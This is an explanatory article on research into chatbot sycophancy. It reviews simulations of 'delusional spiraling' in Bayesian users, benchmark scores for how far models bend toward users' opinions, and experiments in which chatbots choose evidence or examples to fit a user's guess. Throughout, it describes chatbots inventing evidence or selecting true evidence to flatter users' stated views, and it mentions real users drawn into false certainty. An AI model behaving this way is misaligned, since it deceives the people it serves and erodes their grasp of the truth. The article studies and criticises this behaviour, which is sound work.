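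Suppose half of a woman's colleagues are friendly and agree with her 80% of the time, while the other half want something from her and agree 95% of the time. When a colleague agrees with her, the chance that he is friendly falls from 50% to 46%. When he disagrees, it rises to 80%, because few people who wanted a favour would risk disagreeing. If the other half were instead indifferent to her and agreed 40% of the time, disagreement would lower the chance to 25%.

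If companies that care only about approval are less willing to sell a chatbot that contradicts its customers, then a user who gets an unwelcome correction from a chatbot has some evidence that the company behind it cares about more than approval.

### A rational user who suspects nothing

In a long conversation, what the user says affects what the chatbot tells her next. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated this with a user who reasons perfectly from what she assumes about the chatbot. She is trying to decide between two possibilities, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and only one is true. Each round has four steps:

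1. The user states a view. The more strongly she believes it, the more likely she is to state it.
2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of pointing toward the truth.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. At a fixed rate, the sycophancy rate, it reports whatever will most strengthen the view she has just stated, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise it picks a piece at random and reports it truthfully.
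4. The user updates her belief by multiplying her odds, as in the adviser example.

The naive user assumes that the chatbot is always impartial. Her reasoning is faultless, but she starts from a false assumption.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven sycophancy rates from 0 to 1. The user always began with 50% confidence in the false view. They counted a catastrophic delusional spiral whenever her confidence reached at least 99%.

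Users almost never spiralled with an impartial chatbot, because they would have to see twelve more misleading pieces of evidence than accurate ones, and the chance of that is below 1% under these settings. Spirals were significantly more common at every sycophancy rate above zero, even 0.1. When the chatbot was always sycophantic, half the users spiralled.

The user's own statements drive the spiral. At a sycophancy rate of 0.8, the share of misleading evidence she receives is:

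0.8 × (her belief in the false view) + 0.2 × 0.4

At the start this is 48%. It rises to 80% if chance takes her to 90% belief in the false view, and falls to 16% if she leans as strongly toward the truth. An early chance shift in either direction therefore tends to continue. A chatbot that invented evidence at random, without regard to her view, caused significantly fewer spirals at every rate.

Chandra and colleagues also tested a factual sycophant, which reports only true evidence but chooses the piece that suits the user. It caused fewer spirals among naive users, but still significantly more than an impartial chatbot, even at a rate of 0.1. With two pieces to choose from, it can find true evidence for a false view in 64% of rounds.

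### A rational user who knows about the bias

The informed user knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses what to report, but not how often the chatbot is sycophantic. She first treats every sycophancy rate as equally likely. After each reply, she updates her beliefs about both the rate and the truth. If the evidence keeps supporting whatever she has just said, she infers a high rate and gives the evidence less weight.

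Awareness made spirals far rarer. The trade site PPC Land notes that the axis on the graph for informed users runs only to 1.5%, compared with 60% for naive users. But at sycophancy rates from 0.1 to 0.5, spirals were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. From 0.6 upward, they became rarer again.

Such low figures are expected, since sycophancy can't often lead a user like this badly wrong. Well-calibrated people are wrong about 1% of the time when they are 99% sure. Because the informed user's assumptions about the chatbot are correct, Bayes's rule limits her chance of ever reaching 99% confidence in the false view to about 1 in 99, averaged over all the sycophancy rates she considers possible. Her chance can be higher at particular rates.

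Chandra and colleagues compare the user to a judge who knows a prosecutor's strategy. Suppose that 30 of 100 defendants are guilty and the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor designs an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the innocent ones. The judge knows this, so she correctly puts the chance of guilt at 50% for each of the 60 and convicts them all. Her beliefs are accurate on average, but she still convicts 30 innocent people.

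Real users know much less than the informed user. People who read the warning banners, for instance, learned that the chatbot might agree with them when they were wrong, but not how it chose what to say. Chandra and colleagues regard their ideal user as an upper limit on how well people could resist. They also describe two men, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who came to suspect that their chatbots were sycophantic but kept spiralling.

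### Why moderate sycophancy is harder to discount

A higher sycophancy rate makes the chatbot's replies more misleading but also makes the bias easier to detect. In the adviser example, if half of the user's claims are right, an honest adviser agrees with 60% of them. An adviser with an s of 0.1 agrees with 64%, one with an s of 0.5 with 80%, and one with an s of 0.9 with 96%. To have a good chance of telling each from an honest adviser, the user would need to test the first on well over a thousand claims, the second on about 40, and the third on about a dozen.

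A rational user also has good reason to keep listening to a moderately sycophantic chatbot, because some of its replies are honest. In the simulations, informed users largely ignored a chatbot that was nearly always sycophantic and stayed close to 50%. This protected them from false certainty, but they learned almost nothing about the truth.

The factual sycophant is harder to detect. Informed users spiralled significantly more often with it than with an impartial chatbot at every sycophancy rate from 0.2 upward, and it misled them more effectively than the chatbots that invented evidence. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selective truth gives users subtler evidence of sycophancy. In their settings, the factual sycophant behaves more like an impartial chatbot than one that invents evidence does. When the user states the false view, an impartial chatbot supports it in 40% of rounds, a factual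 one that is always sycophantic in 64%, and one that invents evidence in 100%.

A user who knew that a factual chatbot was always sycophantic could still learn from it. It would contradict her only when both pieces of evidence went against her, so a contradiction should multiply the odds against her by 2.25 instead of the usual 1.5. The difficulty is that a real user doesn't know how often the chatbot is sycophantic.

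As a rough guide to real chatbots, Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate of 50 to 70%. Newer models differ more widely. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) used 349 claims to measure how far the support that 18 models express for a claim moves with the user's apparent opinion. A score of 20 means that a model's support moves about a fifth as far as the user's opinion, in log-odds. Among the flagship models of August 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored close to zero in conversation and GLM-5.2 scored 28. If GLM-5.2 would tell a neutral user that a claim was 50% likely, its score implies that it would tell a user who sounded 80% sure that the claim was about 60% likely.

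When users assigned a task that took a doubtful claim for granted, scores were higher, ranging from 17 to 70 for the flagship models. A user should therefore be especially slow to treat a chatbot's compliance as agreement. If she asks for a sales plan based on a mistaken forecast and gets one, she has learned little about whether the forecast is right.

If she knew a model's score, she could correct for it:

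log-odds without the bias = log-odds the reply expresses − (score ÷ 100) × log-odds she expressed

But the score is an average, so the correction could be wrong for any particular claim. It also isn't the share of replies that are sycophantic, so it doesn't show where a model would fall among the simulated rates.

A simpler approach is for the user to hide her opinion by asking a neutral question, as some Reddit users advised. The simulated user can't do this because it has to state a view in every round. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, suggest starting several separate conversations with slightly different leanings. If the chatbot offers conflicting evidence to match each leaning, it may be sycophantic.

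### Examples chosen to fit the user's guess

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show that a milder bias can also mislead an unsuspecting user. Their chatbot produces the kind of evidence one would expect if the user's guess were right, rather than looking for the most flattering evidence. The user takes what it produces for a fair sample of the world. Batista and Griffiths prove that the conversation leaves users' average belief in each hypothesis unchanged.

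Suppose a first clue leaves every user 60% sure of a wrong explanation and 40% sure of the right one. After long conversations, about 60% of users will be nearly certain of the wrong explanation and 40% nearly certain of the right one. As a group they have learned nothing, though almost all of them feel surer. The proof assumes that the probability of a user stating an explanation equals their belief in it. If users always stated the explanation they thought most likely, the average belief would shift further toward the wrong one.

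Batista and Griffiths tested this with a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. They showed 557 people the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but a natural guess is "even numbers going up by two". In each of three rounds, people stated a guess and rated their confidence in it. Between rounds, a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 gave them new sequences.

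The sequence 8-10-12 fits both rules, so how much it supports the narrow one depends on why the chatbot chose it. Suppose sequences can use only the even numbers from 2 to 20. Then 1,000 sequences fit the broad rule and eight fit the narrow one. A user who thinks the chatbot picked at random from the sequences the true rule allows should treat 8-10-12 as 125 times likelier under the narrow rule. If she knows instead that the chatbot picked it to fit her guess, she should learn nothing from it about which rule is true.

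| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list that fitted the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People found the rule far more often with random sequences than with the ordinary chatbot. Discovery rates did not differ significantly between sequences chosen to fit the guess and those chosen to contradict it (p = .143). In a fifth group, which used a chatbot told to validate people enthusiastically, 11.8% found the rule, about twice the share with the ordinary chatbot. The choice of examples therefore seems to have mattered more than an approving manner.

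Before the last confidence rating, 16.1% of people dropped out when the sequences were random and 1.8% when they fitted the guess, which makes the confidence figures somewhat less certain. The experiment also tested only unsuspecting users. Testing people who knew that the chatbot was choosing sequences to fit their guesses would show whether real people can discount such evidence as the informed user does.

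### Arguments the user can check

In the adviser example the user hears only yes or no, but real chatbots also give reasons. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* counted these reasons in conversations about 30 kinds of decision, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. With an ordinary chatbot, 62% of the reasons supported what the user was already inclined to do and 38% went against it.

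These chats made people's choices less polarised. The gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions was 0.22 standard deviations smaller than without a chatbot. A more sycophantic version of the chatbot, with 77% of its considerations supporting the user's side, left the gap almost unchanged.

These results are compatible with the simulations. Chandra and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with an impartial one, while this experiment compared it with no chatbot, and a biased adviser can be worse than an impartial one but better than none. The experiment's conversations also lasted about three minutes, which leaves little time for a spiral.

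The researchers suggest that people may partly discount a chatbot's agreeable language, as an employer discounts top marks from a school that gives them to everyone. People who used AI at least weekly did move further from their initial leanings than those who used it less, perhaps because experience had taught them to discount its agreement. But people who named sycophancy or flattery as a drawback of AI moved no further than anyone else. Users may instead have moved because the chatbot raised points they had overlooked.

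The more sycophantic chatbot moved people less from their initial leanings than the less sycophantic one did. Some of the experts the researchers surveyed had expected flattery to backfire by making people rethink their position, which would have moved them further.

### Wanting agreement and disliking flattery

The users in Chandra and colleagues' simulations care only about the truth. Real users may also want a chatbot to agree with them, and may knowingly choose an agreeable one.

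Ghosh and colleagues include a user's "love for flattery" in a later model. The feedback that strengthens her belief is this love multiplied by the chatbot's tendency to echo her. Once the product passes a threshold, her belief settles at one extreme or the other. If she has no love for flattery, the product is zero, however much the chatbot echoes her. But a chatbot that selects true evidence to suit her adds separate feedback, so even a user who is indifferent to praise can get stuck at an extreme.

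Their model represents an informed user as one with almost no love of flattery, so it treats knowing about flattery and not wanting it as the same thing. In Chan and Sengupta's experiments, people recognised a store's insincerity but still kept a favourable automatic attitude toward the store, which suggests that the two are different. A better model would represent knowledge and desire separately, so that a warning could change one without changing the other.

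Feeling understood could matter even if it never changes how a user weighs a reply. It may bring her back to the chatbot for more rounds, as the three-week study by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues suggests. A simulation that fixes the number of rounds at 100 can't show this effect.

Dislike of flattery could protect users, because someone who finds a chatbot fawning may leave before it does much harm. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, however, people rated the more sycophantic version only 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales. A dislike that mild would drive few people away. A stronger dislike might also lead people to reject sound advice because of its tone.

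The simulations can't show how often spirals happen in real life either. As the news site The Decoder points out, they reduce complex beliefs to a question with two possible answers. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) instead used real chat logs from people who had shown delusional thinking to model how influence between user and chatbot builds up and fades. Such logs can show how a spiral develops, but not how many users are at risk, because everyone in them had already shown delusional thinking.
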